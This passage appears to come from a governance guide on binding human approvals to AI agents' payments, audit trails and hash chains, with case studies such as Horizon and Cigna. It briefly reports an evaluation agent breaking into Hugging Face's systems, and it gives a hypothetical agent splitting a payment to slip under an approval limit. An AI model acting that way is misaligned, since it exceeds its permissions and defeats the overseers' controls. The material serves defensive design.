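4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The provider must also protect the amount, the payee and the displayed information from alteration throughout the process. Otherwise, the code could match the payment even though the payer saw different details.

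The rule does not require a particular technology. In its answer to *Question ID 2020_5366*, the European Banking Authority (EBA) says the provider does not have to compute the code on the payer's device and can link the code to the amount and payee at any stage before the payer's final authorisation. In its answer to *Question ID 2018_4414*, the EBA allows text messages as evidence that the payer has a particular phone, but the provider has to protect any authentication code, payee or amount in the message. The questioner had pointed out that the text-message standard offers no such protection, and the EBA does not explain how a provider could add it.

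Omar's company cannot rely on its bank alone for action binding. The rule governs payment providers, so it applies when someone instructs the bank, but Omar may have approved the payment hours earlier in a different system. If the payments system changes the amount in between, the bank will link its code to the wrong amount. The bank may also be exempt from the rule if the payment goes through a dedicated corporate process that the authorities consider equally secure.

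The rule also leaves a gap for batches of payments, because it only requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Suppose Omar approves €9,000 for a builder and €1,000 for a florist, and a software fault swaps the two amounts. The total and the payees are unchanged, so a code that met only this minimum would remain valid. A company designing its own approval step should tie the approval to each payment in the batch.

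### Binding an agent's action, step by step

Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to anything an agent might do, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In their design, the agent's requests go through a gateway on a separate machine. They credit earlier designs, including Microsoft's, with binding approvals to actions, and they do not claim to have invented the cryptography.

Omar's company already has a gateway in front of its old payments system, which could take on this job. On 12 August, the agent proposes payment 5120, and Dana checks it against the invoice. The rest could work as follows:

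1. The gateway writes the payment's details as a record with fixed fields, in a fixed order and format. It stores the record and gives the agent only a reference number.
2. It computes a digest of the record, a short string that serves as its fingerprint.
3. Omar opens the approval page on his phone. The page comes directly from the gateway, which builds it from the stored record, so the agent cannot alter it.
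4. Omar compares the page with the invoice and confirms with his fingerprint. His phone then signs the digest, together with the reference number and a random number that the gateway never uses again.
5. The gateway verifies the signature with Omar's public key, which can check his signatures but cannot create them.
6. When the agent asks to go ahead, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored record. If the agent sends the details again and they differ, the gateway refuses.
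7. If the approval is still unused at 10:15, it expires.

The record might look like this:

```
{
  "action": "pay_supplier",
  "amount_cents": 480000,
  "approver": "omar",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "expires": "2026-08-12T10:15:00Z",
  "invoice": "INV-2291",
  "payee": "Brandt Office Supplies",
  "payee_account": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "payment": 5120,
  "proposed_by": "payment-agent for dana"
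}
```

The format must be fixed because a digest depends on every character. If one program writes "4800" and another writes "4800.00", the digests will differ even though the payment is the same. Storing the amount as a whole number of cents avoids this. The format shown here is JSON, and a published standard for writing JSON sets the order of the fields and the spacing.

A common way to compute the digest is SHA-256, which turns a record of any length into 64 characters. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, or about 10⁷⁷, so two different records will practically never share one.

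Now suppose that the amount changes to €48,000 after Omar has signed, perhaps because a program misplaces the decimal point. These digests are invented and shortened:

| | Payment that Omar signed | Payment on its way to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €4,800.00 | €48,000.00 |
| Digest | 9f3c…a71e | 52d0…08bb |
| Does Omar's signature match? | Yes | No |

The software stops the payment without having to identify which field changed or why. If it compared only the approver's name or only the payment number, it would let the €48,000 through.

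The comparison has to happen as late as possible. If only the gateway made it, another program could change the amount afterwards and nobody would notice. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the identity company ChainIT, assigns the comparison to the program that sends the instruction to the bank. That program recomputes the digest from the instruction itself and compares it with the digest the approver signed.

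Binding also stops harmless changes, so if Dana corrects a typo in the invoice number, Omar has to approve the payment again. The company can leave out fields that affect nothing, such as internal notes, but it should include everything that determines who gets the money, how much, when and for what. For the suspension of a sole trader, the record would instead name the trader, the reason and the start date, and include a digest of the evidence the approver relied on.

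Omar can approve 60 rent payments with one signature. The gateway can show him the whole list, compute a digest of each payment, and send his phone a digest of the 60 digests to sign. If any rent amount changes, the signature no longer matches, even if the total stays the same. Blackburn and colleagues likewise count a batch approval only if it is bound to the individual payments.

### What the approval page has to show

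Omar's phone signs a short string it receives from the approval page, without displaying what it signs. The protection therefore depends on the page showing the payment that the string belongs to. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the page must list every recipient in the title and make invisible characters visible. If it includes the agent's explanation, it must put the text in a separate, collapsed box and label it as untrusted.

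The explanation could be useful, since the agent may know why an invoice is unusually high. But if Omar reads only "monthly stationery order, same as last time", the agent has in effect written his approval page. For routine payments, the company could show the explanation only when he asks for it.

Whoever runs the gateway could change both the page and the record, so neither Dana nor anyone else who prepares payments should be its administrator.

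Kodathala and colleagues set out seven properties that an approval needs. For Omar's payments, they mean roughly the following:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent cannot read, forge, give or reuse Omar's approval, or change what he sees |
| Effect binding | The gateway executes only the payment whose digest Omar's phone signed |
| Freshness and single use | An approval expires, and works at most once |
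| Trusted rendering | Trusted software builds the page from the record, apart from the labelled explanation, and two different payments never look the same |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider who has only Omar's public key can verify that his phone signed the digest |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only payments within the limits that Omar signed |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot get approval by sending a large number of requests |

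Scope integrity concerns a button that lets the approver "allow similar" actions. The gateway writes the permission, and the approver's phone signs it. The permission may allow any amount up to a maximum, but it always fixes the recipient and the bank account. It also has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. It resembles the €500 standing rule, except that the owner's signature covers its exact limits.

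To resist floods of requests, the gateway shows one request per session at a time and locks out a requester after three refusals. A payments office would have to adjust the lockout, because Omar may refuse three honest but mistaken proposals in a month, and the company wouldn't want that to stop its supplier payments.

A company that buys its agent software will probably have to build much of this itself. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes (the software that runs agents) and concluded from their interfaces that none produces an approval record that a third party could verify. One of the ten has no approval mechanism.

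The gateway adds negligible computing time. On a laptop, it took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request that needed approval, not counting the network or the time a person needs to decide. It is less clear how well people would use the approval page, because Kodathala and colleagues tested only language models and simulated approvers with assumed error rates. Their results therefore cannot show how often Omar would notice a wrong amount.

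Their tests also don't settle whether the approver needs a separate phone. A confirmation page on the agent's own machine, built by trusted software, did as well as the phone in almost every test. But no test tampered with that machine's display, so the tests had little chance of showing a benefit from the phone. Kodathala and colleagues consider a separate phone worthwhile when the agent's machine might be compromised or when someone else will have to verify the approval later. Payments meet the second condition, since an auditor will want to check them.

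### Checking authority again when the money leaves

An approval can be genuine and match the payment exactly but be out of date. Suppose Omar approves an invoice on Friday for payment on Monday, and the company dismisses him for fraud on Saturday. His signature is still valid on Monday. A delegation token doesn't solve this, because it shows who the agent acts for and what it may do, not whether Omar still has the right to approve.

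Blackburn and colleagues propose checking authority at the moment of use. Their rule has ten conditions, all of which must hold just before a payment goes out. Several of them matter to almost any payments office:

- the person's authority is still valid;
- there is enough room left under the spending limit;
- all the required approvals are complete;
- the digest matches;
- nobody has used this authorisation before;
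- the information about the person's authority is recent enough.

The last condition is needed because a system may rely on a stored copy of who may approve what. Blackburn and colleagues limit the age of that copy:

current time − time of the copy ≤ the shorter of two limits

A copy of the state has two age limits, one based on the payment's risk and the other set by company policy, and the shorter one applies. If the limits are 10 and 30 minutes, the system can use a copy made at 10:00 until 10:10. For a payment at 10:12, it must look up the current state first. The system always looks up the current state for high-risk payments, such as those to a new supplier or a changed bank account.

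Checking each payment against a spending limit is not enough, because two payments processed at once can both pass. During Omar's leave, Lena may approve up to €25,000 per supplier. Suppose one supplier has already received €18,000, and she approves two more invoices of €5,000 each. If the system processes both at the same moment, it checks each against the remaining €7,000 and pays both, bringing the supplier's total to €28,000.

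Blackburn and colleagues prevent this by reserving the money first. The system handles the two requests one after the other. The first reserves €5,000 and leaves €2,000, so the second fails and goes to the finance director. If a payment is later cancelled or its approval expires, the system releases the reservation.

Approval from a high-ranking person does not raise anyone else's limit. In the ChainIT example, an agent that may pay up to $5,000 on its own proposes a $50,000 payment. Two authorised people can approve that payment, but the agent's limit for the next payment is still $5,000.

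It is debatable whether a payment should always stop when its approver loses the right to approve. If Omar is dismissed for fraud, the company will want to review every pending payment he approved. If he retires on Saturday, his decision on Friday was as sound as any other, and rejecting it would make the payment late. The company could hold the payments in both cases and pass them to Lena, who can approve the harmless ones in a few minutes. The question rarely comes up when approvals expire after 15 minutes. It matters mainly for payments scheduled days ahead, whose approvals must stay valid until the payment date.

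Vuppala describes a similar check for access requests. Before the system grants access, it checks that the approver still has authority and that the requester is still eligible. For payments, the equivalent would be checking that the supplier's bank account hasn't changed since the approval.

Single-use approvals also need care when a connection fails. If the gateway sends a payment instruction and receives no response, the bank may or may not have paid. Sending the instruction again could pay the supplier twice. Blackburn and colleagues require the program to check the first instruction's status with the bank before it submits another. Vuppala suggests that an identical retry return the original reference number instead of creating a new request.

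*Provable Authority* describes a product that ChainIT sells. The individual controls are sensible and mostly familiar from banking, but the paper offers no test results or other evidence of how well they work together or how often they would wrongly hold up a payment. A small company can get much of the benefit by checking the approver's status and reserving the amount in its existing payments system.

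### What a valid signature does not prove

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols, to prove what their design guarantees. The proofs treat the gateway as trustworthy, and they need more assumptions as the claims get closer to the person:

| Claim | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | None |
| Omar's device signed the digest of the payment that went out | Only the real owner could register the device |
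| Omar approved the payment that went out | The same, and the page showed him the right payment, and he decided from the payment's details rather than the agent's explanation |

Cryptography cannot guarantee the assumptions in the last row. The proofs also treat a device and its owner as a single unit. If Omar leaves his phone and its unlock code with Dana, the phone signs whatever she approves, and every check succeeds, including the digest match. He will seldom want to part with his own phone, but a second phone issued just for approvals can easily end up in a shared drawer. Installing the passkey on the phone Omar uses every day is safer, if he agrees and the company can cancel the passkey when the phone is lost.

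Blackburn and colleagues list other cases that their protocol does not prevent. An authorised person may believe a forged invoice, act under threat or collude with someone else. In each case, the right person has approved exactly the payment that goes out.

Binding can also turn borrowed sign-offs into reviews in name only. Suppose the company had introduced phone approvals without appointing Lena. Omar would receive about 95 payments to approve every working day of his holiday, and he might well approve them all in a few minutes. Every signature would be valid, even if he had not read any of the invoices.

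## Keeping a record that shows who decided

Omar's signature on payment 5120 shows that his phone signed it. An auditor who looks at the payment a year later will also want to know who asked for it, which documents Omar could see and what gave him the right to approve it. The company has to store these answers at the time, because it may not be able to reconstruct them later. Together they form an audit trail, a chronological record that lets an outsider reconstruct who proposed, saw, approved and executed what.

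### What to record

On 16 July, while Omar is on leave, the agent proposes payment 4502, which is €2,150 for a printing firm. Dana checks it and Lena approves it. The approval record could look like this:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for payment 4502 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Which account entered the request? | payment-agent |
| Agent version | Which software, model and instructions produced it? | Release 3.2, model and instructions of 1 July |
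| Person represented | For whom did the agent act? | Dana |
| Display | What could the approver see? | Digests of the approval page, invoice, order and delivery note |
| Approver | Who decided? | Lena, using her own login |
| Authority | Why was she allowed to decide? | Finance director's delegation, version 1, valid 1 to 31 July |
| Time | When did she decide? | 2026-07-16 09:41:20 UTC |
| Decision | What did she decide? | Approved |
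| Reason | Why? | "200 extra copies, confirmed with marketing" |
| Execution result | What happened next? | Bank accepted €2,150 at 09:41:52 UTC |

The agent's version matters because an agent can behave differently after its vendor updates the model, even though its account name stays the same. If the company discovers in September that one release misread invoices from printers, it can search for every payment that release proposed.

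For the display field, the company should keep a copy of what Lena saw rather than a link to the invoice, since someone could replace the linked file. The digest lets an auditor confirm that the copy is unchanged. This proves what Lena could see, but it doesn't prove that she read it.

The authority field should point to a specific version of the delegation or rule. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, note that if a definition can change, a record that gives only its name doesn't show what it meant at the time. They keep every version and link each record to the one that applied. If the finance director raises Lena's limit to €15,000 on 20 July, an auditor can still see that it was €10,000 on 16 July.

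Reasons are most useful for rejections and exceptions. If approvers must also enter a reason for each of the 2,000 routine payments a month, they will just write "OK".

### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on what an agent did. A payments office could fail each of them separately:

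| Condition | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the agent submitted a payment, but not the amount or the bank account |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log leaves out attempts that the system refused |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The log lacks a field that a rule depends on |
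| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the last program in a chain, but not the person who started it |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

The company should also record refused, withdrawn and repeated requests, which are easy to overlook. Suppose the agent proposes paying a builder €12,400, and the system holds the payment for the finance director because it exceeds Lena's limit. The agent then withdraws the proposal and enters two for €6,200 each, which Lena approves. Both approvals look normal on their own, and only the withdrawn proposal shows that the agent split the payment and so avoided the limit.

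Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary, and the examples support this. They also think other candidates, such as timeliness, reduce to these five or are constraints on the design, but they acknowledge having no formal proof.

### How one missing field can defeat a rule

Omar's company does not allow anyone to approve a payment that they requested. Suppose that its log stores fifty facts about each payment, including every document the agent opened, but not the person for whom the agent acted. The log then contains the same entry in two very different cases:

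| Who asked the agent for the payment | Entry in the log | Did Lena follow the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | proposer=payment-agent, approver=lena | Yes |
| Lena | proposer=payment-agent, approver=lena | No |

An auditor cannot tell from this log whether Lena broke the rule. Recording more events of the same kind, or keeping them longer, would not help.

Nian and colleagues prove the general version. Let F be the set of fields that a rule depends on, and R the set of fields that an auditor can recover from all the relevant entries. The auditor can decide whether someone followed the rule only if

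F ⊆ R

which means that every field in F is also in R. Here F contains the requester and the approver, and R contains only the approver. The correct result is neither "complied" nor "violated" but "undecidable".

This point is simple but easy to get wrong in practice. The names "payment-agent" and "lena" always differ, so a program that only compares the two names in the log will report a month without violations when it should report that it cannot check the rule.

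The safest way to avoid this is to start from the rules. Before the workflow goes live, the company can write down each rule it wants to check, list the fields the rule needs and confirm that a test payment fills them. Nian and colleagues also propose measuring the share of rules that can be checked from the record. A company that can check four of its five rules scores 80%. The score counts every rule equally, so it could be high even if the company can't check the most important rule.

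The result covers only rules that a machine can check. No extra field would settle whether Lena gave the invoice enough thought.

### What the measurements show

Detailed records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's requests before they take effect. Aegis checks each request against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed entry in a log. The median delay over 1,000 requests was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than about 23 milliseconds. At the median delay, handling 2,000 payments a month this way would add about 17 seconds of computing time.

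Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. If the same rate applied to supplier payments, someone at the company would have to look at 24 false alarms a month, which would take far more time than the logging.

The evidence for the wider argument is thinner. The researchers developed Aegis themselves, and their tests were small. They did not take a real system through an audit from incident to verdict. Aegis also records the program that made a request more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind it, so it could miss the field the auditor needs in Lena's case.

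A company that leaves a field out can't count on recovering it later. Nian and colleagues tested hidden statistical signals in agents' text that can help identify which agent wrote it when the logs are gone. After they removed all the agents' names, the method scored only 21% to 25% on attributing text to the right agent, and other methods scored at most about 4%.

### Making changes visible with a hash chain

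A complete record is of little use if an administrator can change "lena" to "omar" in the database and nobody notices. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Hash is another word for digest. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Payment 4502 produces four entries. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

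| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | payment-agent, for Dana, proposes €2,150 | 0000 | 7b1e |
| 2 | Dana checks the invoice | 7b1e | c04a |
| 3 | **Lena** approves | c04a | 19f2 |
| 4 | Bank accepts the payment | 19f2 | e6d3 |

Suppose the printing firm turns out not to exist. The log's administrator, a friend of Lena's, changes entry 3 to "Omar approves". When an auditor recalculates the hash of entry 3, she gets 83ac instead of 19f2, so she knows that someone has altered the entry.

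The administrator could replace the stored hash with 83ac, but entry 4 would still contain 19f2 as the previous hash, so the two entries would no longer match. Correcting entry 4 would change its own hash from e6d3 to perhaps 5d70. The next payment's first entry would then no longer match, and each further correction would cause a mismatch in the following entry, up to the end of the log.

A chain is weaker against deletions at its end. If the administrator removes entry 4 before the software adds another, the first three entries still form a valid chain.

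### Why the owner of the log can rebuild it

Calculating the hashes requires no secret, so an administrator who can write to the whole log can change Lena's name and recalculate every later hash with the software that created them. At four entries per payment, a month's log has about 8,000 entries, which an ordinary computer can process in less than a second. The entire altered chain is then valid. A hash chain alone therefore protects the log against someone who can alter a few entries, but not against someone who can rewrite all of it.

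Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they protect their contents. From weakest to strongest, these are unprotected logs, logs that only prevent deletion and reordering, hash-chained logs, and signed logs. But a signature adds little if the administrator who controls the log also controls the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu, who build a signed log at Aurite AI, acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the keys could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who held an earlier export could show that it had changed.

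The company therefore needs evidence outside the administrator's control. There are several ways to get it, and each leaves something uncovered:

| Protection | What it adds | What the administrator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's own signature | The administrator cannot create an approval by Omar, because the key is on his phone | Delete a genuine approval |
| Latest hash and number of entries, sent to the external auditor every evening | A later rewrite or deletion no longer matches the auditor's copy | Change an entry before the evening |
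| Full export, sent to the auditor | The auditor can also see what the original entry contained | Change an entry before the export |
| Receipt signed by the bank | The company's staff cannot forge the bank's account of what it received | Alter facts that the bank never saw |

The SHA-256 hash in each evening message is 32 bytes, so a year of hashes fits into 12 kilobytes. If the administrator puts Omar's name on payment 4502 on 20 July, the rebuilt chain will not match the hash that the auditor received on the 16th. Sending the hash every hour would reduce the unprotected period to an hour.

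An export has to state which period it covers and whether it is complete, because every entry in it can be valid even when others are missing. Oswal and Cadeddu had to correct their own software so that it reports an export as incomplete whenever it cannot confirm that nothing is missing.

### Receipts from the receiving party

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) objects that whoever runs an agent usually also writes the log of its actions, and proposes that the services the agent calls write the evidence instead. Each service signs a receipt that contains the agent's identifier, the type of action, digests of the request and response, the result and the time. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log that independent witnesses also sign. The log adds its own timestamp, which helps expose a receipt backdated with a stolen key.

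The bank's receipt for payment 4502 would be a signed digest of the instruction it received. If someone at the company later changed the amount in its log, the log would no longer match the receipt. But the bank does not know whether Lena or Omar approved the payment, so an ordinary receipt would not reveal a change to the approver's name. The company could fix this by including the hash of entry 3 in the instruction. The receipt would then also cover the approval, though the bank could not read it.

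Figuera acknowledges that an agent that never contacts a service leaves no receipt, that a service can collude with the agent's operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue these receipts. His design is a draft from May 2026, so for now Omar's company will probably have to rely on the bank statement, which already provides an independent record of the amount, payee and date.

### The Post Office Horizon case

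The British Post Office used records against people who could not know who else could make entries in them. From 2000, the subpostmasters who ran its branches under contract did their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied and operated by Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon compared the branch's cash and stock with the amounts expected from its records. Subpostmasters had to make up any shortfall, and many faced criminal charges. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and some 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

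More than 500 subpostmasters brought a case against the Post Office in 2017. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) found that software errors had caused false discrepancies in branch accounts many times, and that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. The parties had disputed before the trial whether a subpostmaster could recognise an inserted transaction, but Fujitsu's witnesses eventually accepted that it could look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

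Nobody could establish exactly what Fujitsu's staff had done with this access. There were no logs of the most powerful users before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs showed only when these users had logged on and off. Expert witnesses for both sides said that even the later logs were of little use. One powerful role was used 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or roughly once every working day, and there was little detail about why.

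Fujitsu also kept separate records of changes to branch data, but staff wrote many of them after the changes were made. The person who requested a change was often also assigned to monitor it. This is the same failure of separation of duties as Dana approving her own payments.

Even the Post Office's lawyers seem to have been surprised by how many people had access. While preparing the case, Gribben wrote in *Remote access*, an email to Fujitsu, that the lists of roles were much longer than expected and appeared to contradict a witness's evidence.

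The Post Office's own staff could also enter transactions, but only from inside a branch. According to Bond Dickinson's *Rider*, a draft by the Post Office's solicitors, the system recorded these transactions under a separate user ID. If that is correct, the designers were able to make the system distinguish support staff from subpostmasters.

Subpostmasters had little chance to challenge the figures. They could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. Keystroke records were in audit data that the Post Office had to request from Fujitsu, which charged for requests. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a branch could not trade in the next period until the subpostmaster had completed a statement based on Horizon's numbers. The system therefore recorded approval from subpostmasters who had no choice, and Fraser concluded that nobody could criticise them for "accepting"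 an entry in that position.

The judgment does not establish how many shortfalls came from inserted transactions, and software errors alone could produce a false shortfall. Fraser also made no findings on individual claims. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) concludes that a number of employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that Horizon showed gains and losses that were not real, but it leaves the supporting evidence to a later volume.

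The case differs from Omar's because the subpostmasters did not have to lend anyone a password. Fujitsu's staff could write to the accounts without going through the branch login, so a passkey or fingerprint reader in the branch would not have stopped them. A name in a log is good evidence only if the organisation knows who else could have put it there and can check what those people did.

At Omar's company, the finance director can apply this in four steps:

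- list everyone who can write to the approval records without logging in as the approver, including the software vendor's support staff;
- log what these people do, not just when they log in, on a system they cannot change;
- require them to make corrections as new entries under their own names and leave the original in place;
- send each approver a weekly list of the approvals in their name, with a simple way to dispute one.

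The weekly list would help Omar discover that someone had inserted an approval or stolen his login. It would work less well if he had lent the login himself, since he would have a reason to keep quiet.

### What the rules on logs require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most of these systems, Article 12 does not explicitly require the logs to show who approved an output.

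It is more specific about remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match. These logs must include at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

An investigator could therefore find out who confirmed that a face in a crowd belonged to a suspect. The Act's minimum list does not include what the verifiers saw on their screens or why they agreed, so a police force that wants to defend its decisions should record those too.

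Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs that are under its control, and Article 26 similarly requires the organisation using the system to keep the logs it controls. Both parties must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's rules on human oversight.

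NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more useful for designing an approval record. US federal agencies select their controls from it, and other organisations can adopt it voluntarily. Several controls bear directly on the problem:

| Control | What it requires | Example for payment 4502 |
|---|---|---|
| AU-3 | Records show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved | Most of the fields in the approval record |
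| AU-9(2) | The organisation stores logs on a different system from the one they describe | A copy outside the payments system |
| AC-6(9) | The system logs the use of privileged functions | A record of what the administrator does |
| AU-10 | Irrefutable evidence shows that a person, or a program acting for that person, performed a given action | Lena's signature on the approval |
| AU-10(3) | The reviewer's identity stays with the information that they reviewed | Lena's approval travels with the payment |
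| AU-10(4) | The system checks the link between reviewer and information before the information moves to another security domain | The gateway verifies the approval before it contacts the bank |

NIST includes AU-10, the control for non-repudiation, only in its recommended set for high-impact systems. None of its standard sets includes the two controls on reviewer identity, so a company that relies on human approval should add them separately. The company will also need its own fields for what the reviewer was shown and the reason for the decision, which AU-3 does not explicitly require.

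### Staff privacy

A record of who made each decision also contains information about how people work. A manager could use it to work out when Dana takes breaks, how many invoices she checks in an hour and how often Lena overrules her. Staff may reasonably object if the company introduces the record to prevent fraud and then uses it to rank them.

The GDPR applies to these records because they concern identifiable people. The company must limit them to what it needs for a stated purpose and may not keep them in identifiable form for longer than necessary. National employment law can add conditions. In Germany, for instance, a works council has a right to a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace.

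Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a record is designed, rather than a reason not to keep one. They suggest methods such as selective recording and redaction, but do not test which would leave an auditor with enough evidence. A payments office could reasonably start by recording decisions and leaving out keystrokes, screen recordings and mouse movements. Lena's reason for approving an invoice is relevant to an audit, but a recording of her screen would also capture her private messages. The company can also restrict who may search the log for a particular employee's entries, and record each search.

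A record can sometimes leave out details of the action. When an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined, the system Oswal and Cadeddu describe refuses it and records only the field names, such as "recipient" and "amount", because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. Field names are enough for a refused request because nothing happened, but an auditor could not reconstruct a completed payment from them.

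Deleting personal data can break a hash chain, because removing a name from an entry changes the entry's hash. The company can avoid this by keeping personal details in a separate database and putting only their hash in the chain, so that deleting the details leaves the chain intact. The software should add a long random number to the details before hashing them, and delete that number along with the details. Otherwise, someone could try the names of all the company's employees until one produced the right hash.

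### How long to keep the records

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping records is too short for payments. If Lena approves an invoice in January and the auditor examines that year's accounts the following March, the record of her approval must last 14 months. Tax and accounting laws in European countries commonly require companies to keep invoices for five to ten years. Companies should keep the approval record as long as the invoice, because the invoice cannot show who agreed to pay it.

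The company can usually delete more detailed data, such as the agent's intermediate steps, sooner. It might keep this data for 18 months, which would cover the annual audit. It has to stop deleting records as soon as someone disputes a payment. The person whose name is on the approval should have access to the same records as the company.

Some disputes far outlast normal retention periods. Police are still investigating possible crimes in the Horizon scandal. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that they hold eight million documents and aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, about 28 years after the system's introduction. A company can't keep every log that long, but it can preserve the relevant ones when the first credible complaint arrives.

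### Tracing an agent from another organisation

These records help only when the agent's owner is known. Suppose an agent sends Omar's company 300 convincing requests to change suppliers' bank details. The company has the emails and the network addresses they came from, but these may not reveal who runs the agent.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of tracing an agent to its owner to divided evidence. The affected organisation sees what the agent does, while the vendor that hosts the agent's language model sees the requests to the model and the customer account behind them. Neither can easily connect its evidence to the other's. In 2026, an agent from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed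 unusual activity in its evaluation. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two halves:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal in something that the agent will read. In a reply to one of the emails, this could be an unusual reference code.
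2. It notes the short period in which the agent is likely to read the reply.
3. It asks the model's vendor to search its logs for the code in that period.
4. If the vendor finds a match, it can identify the account, warn the customer or stop the agent.

A criminal could remove the code before the text reaches the model. To handle this, the researchers use combinations of features that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a conversation, so that removing them would make the agent worse at its job. In experiments, exact codes worked almost perfectly against operators who did not try to evade them, and the combinations of features still worked when operators did try.

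The method works only if a vendor hosts the model, keeps suitable logs and agrees to search them, so it cannot trace a model that runs on the criminal's own computers. It also identifies only the customer account. If 50 employees share one account, the vendor cannot tell from the account alone which of them started the agent.

Organisations that work together can make tracing much easier by agreeing beforehand how they will do it. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that responsibility can get lost each time one agent passes a task to another, because organisations rarely assign it explicitly. If a supplier's agent sends invoices to Omar's company, the contract can require both sides to log the same reference number for each invoice, name a person responsible for each agent and preserve their records once either side reports a problem. An investigator could then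 follow a disputed invoice from Lena's approval back to the person at the supplier whose agent sent it.

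## Checking that approvers really review

Lena could have approved payment 4502 without reading the invoice, and every control described so far would still have worked. The right person would have signed under her own name for the payment that the bank made. The company has to test reviewers to find out when they approve without reviewing.

### Sworn statements about unread files

In many US states, a lender must go to court before it can take a borrower's home. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, in which an employee swears to know the facts of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed these affidavits for the lender GMAC Mortgage, told homeowners' lawyers under oath in 2009 and 2010 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. If he worked 160 hours a month, he had about 58 seconds for each. He looked at the figures and the borrower's name, but he did not check for the supporting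 documents and did not know what else an affidavit contained.

Other lenders did much the same, and the practice became known as robo-signing. The term also covers forged signatures, but Stephan signed his own name. Several large banks suspended foreclosures in the autumn of 2010.

The Federal Reserve and other regulators then examined 14 loan companies and about 2,800 files for their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). The borrowers in those files were seriously behind on payments, so the central claim in most of the affidavits was probably true. The regulators also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because bankruptcy law protected the borrower. Nominal review can continue for years because most proposals are right, but it fails the few people whose cases are exceptions.

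### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a much faster process at the US health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks the treatment on a bill and the patient's diagnosis against Cigna's list and flags the claim if they do not match. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

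At that speed, the 300,000 claims took 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours. At two minutes a claim, the 300,000 would have taken 10,000 hours, enough to occupy about 31 doctors full time for the two months. Alan Muney, who led the team that developed the system at Cigna, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

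Cigna disputes the report. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments. On its website, Cigna says the process covers about 50 procedures, the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and medical directors review claims whose codes do not match. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides of a lawsuit, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

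The 94% figure doesn't show whether doctors reviewed the claims they denied, because no doctor was involved in those payments. The number of flagged claims that doctors decided to pay would be more useful, but neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's replies give it. Even then, a number close to zero could mean either that the doctors signed without looking or that Cigna's list was so accurate that they found little to correct.

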